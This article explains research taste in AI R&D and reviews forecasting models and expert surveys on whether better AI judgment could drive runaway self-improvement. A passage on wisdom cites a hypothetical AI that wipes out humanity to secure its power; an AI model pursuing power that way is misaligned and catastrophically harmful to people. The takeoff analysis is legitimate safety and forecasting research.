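# AI research taste and the speed of AI development

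## Research taste and the worry about speeding up AI

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to pick research questions, design experiments and interpret results when no rule gives the answer. Scientists have talked about it for decades, mostly as something a student picks up from a good supervisor. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) took an interest in it because AI systems now do much of the coding in AI research, and some forecasters expect judgment to limit progress next. If they are right, AI systems with better judgment would bring more capable AI sooner, which is a problem for anyone who wants to improve their judgment to make them safer.

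Suppose two researchers at the same laboratory each have one GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) and the same AI assistant to write their code. Both want to bring a small language model up to a certain score, and every experiment takes two hours. Researcher A reaches that score after twenty experiments and researcher B after ten. Luck aside, the difference must come from which experiments they ran and what they learned from them.

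*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, measures this kind of difference with a compute multiplier. This is the computing time one researcher needs to reach a given score, divided by the time another needs. Here A needs 40 GPU hours and B needs 20, so B has a multiplier of 2 relative to A. Replacing A with B helps the laboratory as much as a GPU that runs twice as fast. A second GPU would not help in quite the same way, because it would allow two experiments at once but no extra rounds of learning from results. The multiplier might be smaller or larger with other tasks, a bigger budget or a worse coding assistant.

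### Choosing the problem and choosing the experiment

Strategic taste is the part of research taste used to choose which problems and directions are worth pursuing. Experimental taste, which some authors call tactical taste, is the part used to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them once the problem is fixed. The researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* made a similar distinction between high-level planning of research directions and detailed planning of experiments. A and B differ only in experimental taste, because both had the same target from the start. TasteVal also covers only experimental taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn list among its limitations that it doesn't measure skill at picking problems worth solving.

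Richard Hamming's 1986 talk *You and Your Research* is an early and widely read source on the strategic half of research taste. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, described asking the chemists he ate lunch with there what the important problems in their field were. Some time later he asked which important problems they were working on, and then why they were working on something else. He called a problem important only if solving it would have large consequences and researchers had a way to attack it, so he excluded time travel and antigravity, which nobody knows how to approach. A researcher with strategic taste has to weigh what an answer would be worth against the chance of getting one, usually with little evidence about either.

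Hamming's talk is weak evidence because he chose the cases himself and knew how the careers had turned out. It does show why problem choice is hard to test, because it may take years to judge a research direction, while an experiment can be judged the same afternoon.

### Where judgment enters the research cycle

AI research is a loop in which a researcher asks a question, designs an experiment to answer it, writes the code, runs it and interprets the result, which suggests the next question. For example, in a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote for illustration, a researcher has about 5 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of raw web pages in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting new text, with every language counting equally. The raw pages contain 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin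 but only 12 million of Zulu.

The sample task comes with a research question, but in a real laboratory someone first has to decide to spend GPU time studying the choice of training text rather than, say, a new training method. A poor strategic decision at this stage can waste all the work that follows.

The next step is design, and the sample run starts with a deliberately simple experiment that gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, filters nothing, and repeats the Zulu and Basque pages until they fill their shares. This provides a baseline for later experiments, though nobody expects it to perform best, and its separate score for each language may show where the problems are. The researcher then has many options, such as filtering out the cookie notices and spam, repeating the Zulu pages less often, or changing the order of the pages, and each one takes hours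 of GPU time.

Writing the code takes little research judgment if the description is good enough. In TasteVal, a separate AI agent writes the code, and a monitor checks each description before that agent sees it. Running the experiment is mostly waiting, and the only decision is whether to stop a run that is going badly to save the remaining hours.

The researcher then has to interpret the results. Suppose the filtered text gives a slightly lower error than the plain mixture. The filter may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, since training involves random choices and two runs of the same recipe rarely score the same. A careful researcher repeats a run to see how much scores vary by chance. Without that check, a researcher might build the next five experiments on a filter that doesn't help.

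The division of labor inside AI companies loosely follows these steps. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, research scientists typically come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power among projects. Research engineers typically write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. The report also lists four kinds of work in what seems to be increasing order of difficulty to automate: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. When the workshop's organizers wrote the report, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two.

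Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work much more finely, into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Lists like this help, but they can make judgment seem confined to a few separate tasks. An engineer who decides whether an odd result is a bug or a discovery is also using research taste.

### Experiments, software and the feedback loop

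Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Toner and colleagues include any use of AI that speeds up this work, up to full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process.

Two quantities with similar names matter here. Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory has for running research experiments. Effective compute describes what goes into the finished model: the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds methods that get the same result from a third of the computation, its effective compute goes up sixfold. (Companies sometimes call such an efficiency gain a compute multiplier as well, though it compares training methods and not researchers.)

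A laboratory uses experiment compute to find better training methods, which raise effective compute and produce a more capable model. If the new model also has better research taste, the next batch of experiments yields more for the same GPU hours, so each model can help produce a better one without the laboratory buying more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this general kind of feedback could outrun diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to be harder to find than the last. Whether it would depends on how fast research ability grows compared with how fast improvements get harder to find, so progress could still slow down even with this feedback.

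### The worry, premise by premise

Part of the worry is plain arithmetic. Suppose coding takes up a share *p* of a research project's time, and AI makes the coding *s* times as fast. The project as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes 60 percent of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As one part of a process speeds up, the other parts increasingly determine how long the whole takes. In AI research, those other parts include waiting for experiments and deciding which to run.

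From there the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems are taking over the coding. Tests on software tasks bear on this, and so do accounts of how AI companies work. Toner and colleagues found that engineering, and coding above all, was where AI helped most in 2025, though they also cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By May 2026 Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) described engineers and researchers handing over ever larger pieces of work. Of the five claims this one has the firmest support.

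2. Experiments stay scarce. An assistant can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but every one of them needs time on a chip. The relevant evidence is economic: what laboratories spend on computing, and growth models that treat labor and compute as separate inputs to research. Scarcity could ease somewhat without new chips. Researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested smaller experiments, and more work on improvements that need no large ones.

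3. Judgment then limits progress. When code is cheap and experiments are dear, a laboratory gains most from choosing its experiments well. Growth models bear on this too, among them the AI Futures Model, whose forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI research taste improves. So do the opinions of working researchers and controlled experiments like the case of A and B.

4. Judgment is a general skill. A researcher who can tell a real effect from a lucky run can do so whether the experiment is meant to make a model more capable or to catch it deceiving its users. To test this, one can train an AI system's judgment in one field and measure it in another, or check whether the systems that judge capability research well also judge safety research well.

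5. So improving AI judgment for the sake of safety also speeds up AI capabilities. The name for that speed-up is spillover. Reports from inside AI companies can show whether better judgment does in fact quicken the work there, and comparisons of training methods can show whether some give more safety for the same spillover.

Whether better judgment can make up for scarce experiments depends on what judgment is, and sources disagree about this. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a standard economic model in which, with compute held fixed, software progress has a maximum speed that no number of AI researchers can exceed, however clever they are. In that model, better thinking is one more kind of labor, and extra labor eventually adds nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn treat experimental taste as a multiplier on compute, so better taste raises the maximum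 speed. Both views can be right within limits. Good judgment can stop a laboratory from wasting experiments, but once it wastes none, further gains have to come from better ideas about what to try.

Toner and colleagues describe another way the argument could fail. As AI takes over some research activities, people may keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Judgment would then be one bottleneck in a series, and improving it would speed up progress only until the next bottleneck.

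For safety, the argument depends mostly on the claim that judgment is general. Someone can accept that taste will set the pace of AI research and still think that safety requires a different kind of judgment, which people could improve separately. Experimental taste may also be more general than strategic taste. Interpreting a noisy result is much the same in every field, while picking a problem depends on knowing the field, as Hamming's chemists knew chemistry, and on what one wants to achieve.

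The conclusion leaves open how much spillover there would be. A training method that greatly improved an AI system's sense of danger and also cut its use of experiment compute by 2 percent would have spillover, but few people would reject it for that reason. It also matters what would have happened anyway. Jaffe and Sherburn raise the possibility that experimental taste has so far improved as a by-product of general gains in capability, without anyone training for it directly. In that case, safety researchers would not stop judgment from improving by avoiding work on it. But if they did work on it, they might be the ones to show companies how to train it on purpose.

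### Wisdom and differential development

People who want better AI judgment for safety's sake usually mean wisdom, which is broader than research taste. Wisdom here means good judgment about aims, risks, the limits of one's knowledge and when to stop, as distinct from skill at reaching a given goal. A researcher with superb experimental taste could find the best mixture of web pages for the nine-language model without ever asking whether anyone should train it.

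In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, a 2024 announcement with the research group AI Impacts, Cotton-Barratt describes wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. The example of something smart but unwise is a plan in which every step follows cleverly from the one before, but the plan as a whole drifts from its purpose and ends up working against it.

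The case for advancing this early is that AI will put people in situations they have no experience with, such as deciding whether AI systems have rights, and trustworthy advice would be most useful before they decide. AI systems that act on their own could also make irreversible errors. Cotton-Barratt imagines one that wipes out humanity to secure its power and, on later reflection, regrets it.

The strategy behind this is differential development, which means advancing protective technologies or insights faster than the dangerous ones they protect against. The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed it as differential technological development. He started from the premise that bans can fail. Somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. But people can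 influence the order in which technologies arrive, so Bostrom argued that they should speed up vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, extended the idea from technologies to knowledge under the name differential intellectual progress. They wanted work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capability.

AI wisdom is hard to place in this scheme. Bostrom classed developments that advance offense and defense equally as neutral for security, except when they are in the hands of responsible countries. If wisdom and research taste are largely one skill, work on AI wisdom might be close to neutral, or worse if safety research needs calendar time more than clever assistants. Cotton-Barratt considers the objection that all this is just capabilities work and allows that it may be, since wisdom is a kind of capability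 and probably needs advanced general abilities. But at a given level of general ability, a system's wisdom could have kept up or fallen behind, and Cotton-Barratt worries about a world where AI can automate smart actions well before wise ones.

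## Models of how better judgment speeds AI research

Better AI judgment might speed up AI research by 2 percent or set off a runaway process, depending on how judgment combines with coding and computing power. The AI Futures Project, which earlier published the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, treats research taste as a separate input in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group expects better taste to be the main driver of any rapid self-improvement without extra chips. It warns that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

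### From coding to research to superintelligence

The model follows one leading AI company through three stages. In the first, AI takes over the coding. This stage ends when the company has an Automated Coder, an AI that could run on 5 percent of the company's computing power and let it progress as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.

To estimate when this will happen, the authors start from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates coding tasks by how long they take a person and tracks how long a task AI can complete. The authors extend that trend to the task length that they guess would amount to full automation. They adjust the trend for factors such as slower growth in computing power and the help that AI already gives researchers. The guess is a weak point, since nobody knows what task length would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines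 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore tries two other starting points, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, and gets similar dates.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI with the research taste of the company's best human researcher. It would have to match a research staff in which everyone had that person's taste, using 1 percent of the company's computing power. After that, the company no longer needs human researchers. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI taste is when coding becomes automatic and how fast it improves after that. It also depends on how much a company gains from unlimited coding while its experiments are still scarce.

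In the third stage, AI systems improve AI without people. The first milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. Another is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which requires the same doubled lead across virtually all cognitive tasks. The third stage takes months in some simulations, but in others the self-improvement stalls and the company needs more chips to go further.

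### Why extra coding stops helping

In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which is roughly how much experimental work the company gets done. Throughput *X* depends on coding labor *L* and experiment compute *C*:

*X* = (*α* × *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *α* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. The model's median value for *ρ* is about −0.155. Because *ρ* is negative, no amount of coding can fully replace missing compute. The model also applies diminishing returns to each input before combining them. Coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as much labor.

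Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 0.7 and the company starts with one unit of each input. A hundred times as many coders would raise throughput 1.8 times, ten thousand times as many would raise it 2.9 times, and unlimited coding would raise it only tenfold. But the paper's 90 percent range for how much unlimited coding would speed up research is 2 to 201 times, so it is very uncertain when a company would stop benefiting from more code.

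Taste multiplies the whole of *X*, so doubling taste doubles research effort no matter how scarce experiments are. The company runs the same number of experiments and learns twice as much from them. Experiment compute has an exponent of 0.65 in the model, to allow for diminishing returns. Once coding is unlimited, a company would need about 2.9 times the experiment compute to match the gain from doubling taste.

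### When better taste speeds itself up

The model's scale for taste is based on differences between people. The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, a figure that draws on a small survey. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. Each doubling of effective compute raises an AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, and so multiplies it by a fixed factor. Let *m* be the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. With *m* = 0.5, for example, effective compute has to double twice for taste to double once.

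A second number, *β*, expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find. When software efficiency *S* doubles, the company needs 2^*β* times the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. With taste written as *T*, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

*T* × *X* / *S*^*β*

If AI does all the research, and the company gets no more chips and no better at coding, throughput *X* is constant and effective compute can grow only through software efficiency. Since taste grows as *S*^*m*, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*). If *m* is larger than *β*, the result is a taste-only singularity, a feedback loop in which gains in research taste alone make each doubling of AI capability faster than the last. If *m* is smaller than *β*, progress continues but slows, and each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *m*) times as long as the one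 before.

The table works through two cases with invented numbers, both with *β* = 0.4 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| | *m* = 0.6 | *m* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taste after one doubling of effective compute | 1.52 times | 1.23 times |
| Effort needed for the same growth rate | 1.32 times | 1.32 times |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |
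| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 24 months |

The two companies look similar at first, since their second doublings take about ten and thirteen months. An outside observer would struggle to tell from one doubling which kind of loop a company was in, especially if the measurements were noisy.

The paper uses the same condition but instead counts doublings of AI's speed-up of research. In the taste-only case, the speed-up doubles when taste doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the last. That gives 0.79 and 1.26 for the two cases in the table and leaves the threshold unchanged.

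The derivation also omits the full model's limits on how good taste can get, which eventually slow progress, and its continued growth in coding and computing power. Growing compute can matter more than the difference between the two cases. If the slower company, with *m* = 0.3, doubles both its training and experiment compute while its software efficiency doubles, better models improve its taste and the extra chips allow more experiments. With unlimited coding, its software efficiency ends up growing about 1.8 times as fast as before. A company can therefore speed up a great deal without reaching a taste-only singularity.

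Another simplification is to assume that a discovery improves the AI researchers at once, even though someone has to train a new model first. The original version of the takeoff model also assumed this. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues began simulating training runs, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

### What the authors' own numbers give

Forecaster Eli Lifland's median parameters, about 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, do not produce a taste-only singularity. With these values, a doubling of effective compute improves taste by about 19 percent but makes further progress about 24 percent harder. If only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations with his parameters, however, successive doublings get faster. In 17 percent, they get faster at least as sharply as in the group's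 earlier *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

These percentages reflect the authors' uncertainty about their own inputs and are not measured frequencies. The median case is also close to a runaway loop. If *β* stayed the same, a taste slope 27 percent steeper would close the gap, and nobody has measured the slope nearly that precisely. The AI Futures Project says it based its estimate of the slope on how quickly AI systems moved through the range of human performance on various other measures. That estimate is too steep if taste improves more slowly than those other skills did, perhaps because it is harder to score and so harder to train, and too shallow if companies just haven't tried to train taste yet.

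In the group's earlier model, doublings shortened by nearly a third, while in the new one they lengthen by a fifth. The group attributes most of the difference to a new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. Lifland's overall forecast is somewhat faster than the model's. He puts the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60 percent, compared with the model's 43 percent, mainly because AI might also automate hardware work and companies might move to research that needs fewer experiments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

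A model can also predict accelerating research without including research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same rule for ideas getting harder to find, but its speedup depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when that share rises from 90 to 99 percent, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention. The model combines labor and compute in a way that has no ceiling, so the extra attention always helps. It took about fifteen hours to make and comes with a warning that opinions on the parameters and some of the assumptions could change. Still, it shows that someone can expect fast progress without holding any particular view about research taste.

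### Estimates from software trends

Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the feedback loop using historical data, comparing how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the number of researchers working on it had been growing. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 15 months, about the rate OpenAI found for running image recognition programs between 2012 and 2017, and the research workforce doubles every 20 months, an invented figure. Dividing 20 by 15 gives a return of 1.33, meaning software efficiency doubles 1.33 times for every doubling of research effort.

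Once AI does the research, better software itself increases the research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. If the return is above 1, and only then, each doubling of software adds enough effort to make the next doubling quicker. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calls this return *r*. Eth and Davidson thought the historical evidence probably put it above 1. In a taste-only loop, *m*/*β* plays the same role, and Lifland's median numbers put that ratio at about 0.79.

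Their evidence is more direct because it concerns software efficiency itself, while the AI Futures Project had to estimate its slope from other skills. But a historical trend can't show what caused it. Experiment compute grew along with the number of researchers, and if the extra experiments produced many of the improvements, the data overstate what researchers would achieve on a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson see two major obstacles, the limited compute for experiments and the time needed to train each new system. They consider both surmountable, since better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

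Forethought's follow-up model represents judgment only indirectly, by converting better AI researchers into an equivalent number of extra ones working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than the quality of taste. The conversion works for small differences in quality, where one good researcher may be worth three average ones. It makes less sense for large differences, because there may be ideas that no number of average researchers would have. A constant conversion rate can still give sensible results if each further step in quality is equally useful, but the AI Futures Model makes the same assumption about standard deviations.

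The value of quality is also uncertain. With the follow-up model's median parameters, ten times the effective training compute makes research four times as fast. An alternative calculation using survey answers gave 2.2 times. Treated as taste slopes, which is only a rough comparison, these figures come to about 0.60 and 0.34, close to the two invented cases in the table. With *β* at 0.4, only the higher slope would produce a runaway loop.

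### A threshold in capability points

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked what would have to be true of AI's overall effect on research for progress to accelerate, rather than building up the loop from assumptions about researchers. They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. More efficient algorithms affect the discovery of further ones directly, by making the next step easier or harder, and indirectly, through more capable AI that helps with the research. If the elasticities for these two effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even when all outside inputs stay fixed.

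This generalizes the earlier condition. In the AI Futures Model, the direct effect is 1 − *β*, and the effect through better AI taste is *m*. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when *m* exceeds *β*.

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues restate it as a requirement that the product of three quantities exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is similar to Forethought's *r*. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI capability rises as algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5, or about 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort rises with each additional index point. Nobody has measured this well, so they calculate the value it would have to exceed,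 which is 1/6.5, or 0.154.

For the loop to be strong enough, an AI one point more capable would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual value starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 0.09 per point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

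The paper says that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate and that labor is only one input to research. Both points make the true figure lower than 0.09. However, 0.09 is an average over more than a year, and the paper says the value of a point is probably rising, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly progress for the entire process of building a model. Using that figure in the same formula, with research effort still tripling, would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 0.07, so 0.09 would be enough. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold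 in six months, and if research effort is now growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the numbers are too uncertain for it to be very reassuring.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it, because AI will probably help more with some parts of model building than with others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient. The whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvement in that one process can never more than double the
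 original efficiency. The paper calls the result a growth spurt. According to the paper, AI will probably help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, where checking an idea takes many.

This model has no separate variable for taste, which the paper lists as future work. The paper mentions taste as one reason human labor might remain a bottleneck, because AI agents without it could help with only some parts of research. The forecast can still account for taste indirectly. If a more capable AI also has better judgment, a good measurement of how much each point of capability helps research would include the benefit of that judgment. But the measurement wouldn't separate this benefit from that of faster coding, so the model can't be used to estimate the spillover from training judgment alone.

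### One number for taste

The AI Futures Model can separate taste from coding, but it gives each researcher or AI a single taste score. That score combines experimental taste with strategic taste, although an AI might improve quickly at designing experiments and slowly at choosing problems. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which starts from a later version of the model, divides taste differently, into two skills. The first is getting improvements found in small experiments to carry over to large training runs. The second is making sure that the scores being improved reflect something of real value. A company finds out whether it succeeded at the first each time it trains a large model, but the second is harder to check and so presumably harder to train.

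In the AI Futures version, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The variant keeps that rate for carrying results over to large runs but lowers it to 0.5 for judging real value. This slower improvement in judging real value delays the predicted arrival of an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the later date is no better supported than the earlier one.

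The same split can determine whether there is a runaway loop. If two skills multiply each other, their slopes add. Suppose *m* is 0.6, an invented value, with half coming from each skill, and *β* is 0.4 as before. If one skill then improves at only a sixth of its former rate, *m* falls to 0.35 and progress no longer accelerates. Training an AI in only one of the two skills might therefore do little for the pace of research while the other limits it.

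Averaging taste across staff causes a different problem. In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across all positions, including those AI has filled. If nine researchers have a taste of 1 and a tenth has a taste of 3.7, the average is 1.27. An AI with a taste of 1.5 replaces the nine and raises the average to 1.72, a gain of 35 percent. But if the tenth researcher already chooses everyone's experiments, the company's effective taste is already near 3.7, and the AI adds almost nothing until its taste is better than that person's. The gains would then come later and more suddenly than in the model. An average of separate scores also leaves out the possibility that people and AI might do better together than either would alone.

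The scale becomes doubtful above the human range. A superintelligent AI researcher has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, that means 9.3 standard deviations and a taste of about 51, before any limits on taste apply. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^20 would be that far out, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Colleagues can at least compare researchers within the human range, where taste rises from 1 to 3.7, but extending the scale to 51 assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. The further steps might be worth more, if a much better researcher would find ideas that nobody else could have, or less, if the best human researchers already avoid most of the wasted experiments.

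In the model, an AI's taste depends only on effective compute, so a company that runs few experiments improves its AI's taste as quickly as one that runs many, provided their models are equally strong. Human researchers get much of their taste from running experiments, and some of it goes out of date when the field moves to new methods. If the same is true of AI, a shortage of experiments would also slow the growth of its taste, and *m* would be smaller for a company that couldn't buy more chips.

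## Expert opinion on what limits AI research most

Some of the most important numbers in these models come from asking small groups of AI researchers. The four surveys and sets of interviews that bear most directly on research taste had 8, 5, 8 and 12 participants. The answers are still useful because the participants have seen colleagues choose good and bad experiments, and because their reasons can be checked against later evidence.

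### Important decisions that take little time

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives the full results of the Epoch AI interviews that separated high-level from detailed planning. Eight researchers and engineers each spent an hour describing their work and predicting what AI would automate in the next five years. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies, and the rest came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

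Six of the eight experts called planning and choosing hypotheses extremely important to a project, though their descriptions suggest that this work takes little time. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. Counting working hours would therefore make coding look like the main limit on research, even if the choice of topic mattered more.

Their forecasts for coding varied. Two people expected agents that would turn a plain-language description into working code and finished experiments. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect on research, and one of them considered a gain of 20 to 50 percent optimistic. By May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, reported that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories coded entirely through AI systems. The two who had expected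 agents were closest, and the change took less than two years.

All eight also expected AI to automate coding before it automates forming hypotheses or analyzing results. This was easier to predict because coding assistants were already widely used in 2024.

Two participants suggested that researchers may need to know the details of their own code to understand their experimental results. One of them argued that writing new code themselves makes researchers notice all the decisions in it, which helps when something goes wrong later. If that's right, coding agents could make researchers faster but weaken their experimental taste, making it scarcer at a time when laboratories need more of it.

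### Nine hundred times the labor

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a more extreme scenario. Thirty AI copies with the same skills replace each employee, and each copy works thirty times as fast. The company then has 900 times the labor, but its computing power grows only at the usual rate. The researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress, and how much particular improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project.

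| Researcher | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times | 2 to 2.5 times over ten years |
| B | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | 3.3 times over five years |
| C | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 20 times over sixty years |
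| D | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster | 2.5 to 3.3 times over ten years |
| E | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 5 to 10 times over ten years |

Most of the five experts named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and none expected anything close to a 900-fold speed-up. They disagreed more about how much better experiment design would help, with estimates ranging from a 10 percent gain to a fivefold one. The arguments for a small gain were that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. One researcher instead thought that a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, so a company that ran more of those would gain a lot.

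These estimates don't cover the effect of better taste, because the copies in the scenario have more time to think than the originals but no better judgment. A company whose copies also had better judgment might progress faster than these estimates suggest.

The researchers' estimates were also inconsistent. Researcher E's separate gains multiply to about 1.5 at most, even including better use of staff and chips, yet E expected AI to progress five to ten times as fast over a decade. The group as a whole showed the opposite mismatch. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, found that the separate gains typically multiplied to about 14, while direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5. People who give such different answers to nearly the same question are mostly guessing, and the five researchers stressed how uncertain they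 were.

### The best researcher and the median one

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked about the quality of researchers more directly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4. The median answer was 6.25, and 3.25 for the choice of experiments alone. If skill at choosing experiments and skill at engineering multiply, engineering accounts for a factor of about 1.9, so these eight thought that judgment separated the best from the median more than engineering did.

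The same forecasters later surveyed 12 people for the AI Futures Model. The answers informed the model's assumption that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The AI Futures Project describes this as top researchers getting 3.7 times as much value from each experiment they select as median researchers do.

The forecasters also used the 12 answers to check the assumption that every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. They compared the gap between the 90th percentile and the top with the wider gap between the median and the top. Per standard deviation, the upper gap was worth 1.01 times as much as the wider one if the respondents were picturing a group of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 times as much if they were picturing 100. Both ratios are close to 1, which fits the assumption within the human range, but they rest on only 12 people's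 impressions, and the forecasters themselves put little weight on them.

If the 12 people were a random sample, the true median opinion would lie between the third-lowest and third-highest answers about 96 percent of the time. The more people disagree, the wider that range is. On the similar question of experiment design, the highest estimate in the table is more than four times the lowest.

An error much smaller than that could change the forecast. In the AI Futures Model, the taste slope *m* is proportional to the logarithm of the gap between the best and the median researcher. With Lifland's other median values, a gap of about 5.3 instead of 3.7 would be enough for a taste-only singularity. The impressions of 12 people are probably too imprecise to distinguish 3.7 from 5.3.

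The eight friends weren't a random sample either, and they may share the outlook of the forecasters who asked them. None of them had ever seen a company staffed only by people as good as its best researcher, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Large surveys also have their own problems. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics two questions that sound nearly the same. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

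### What top researchers earn

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salary differences as evidence that researchers vary greatly in how well they choose experiments. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that star researchers earn more than $30 million a year. That is over ten times what most of their colleagues at leading AI companies earn, and hundreds of times what a postdoc earns. If pay were proportional to research ability, the gap in ability would be far larger than 3.7.

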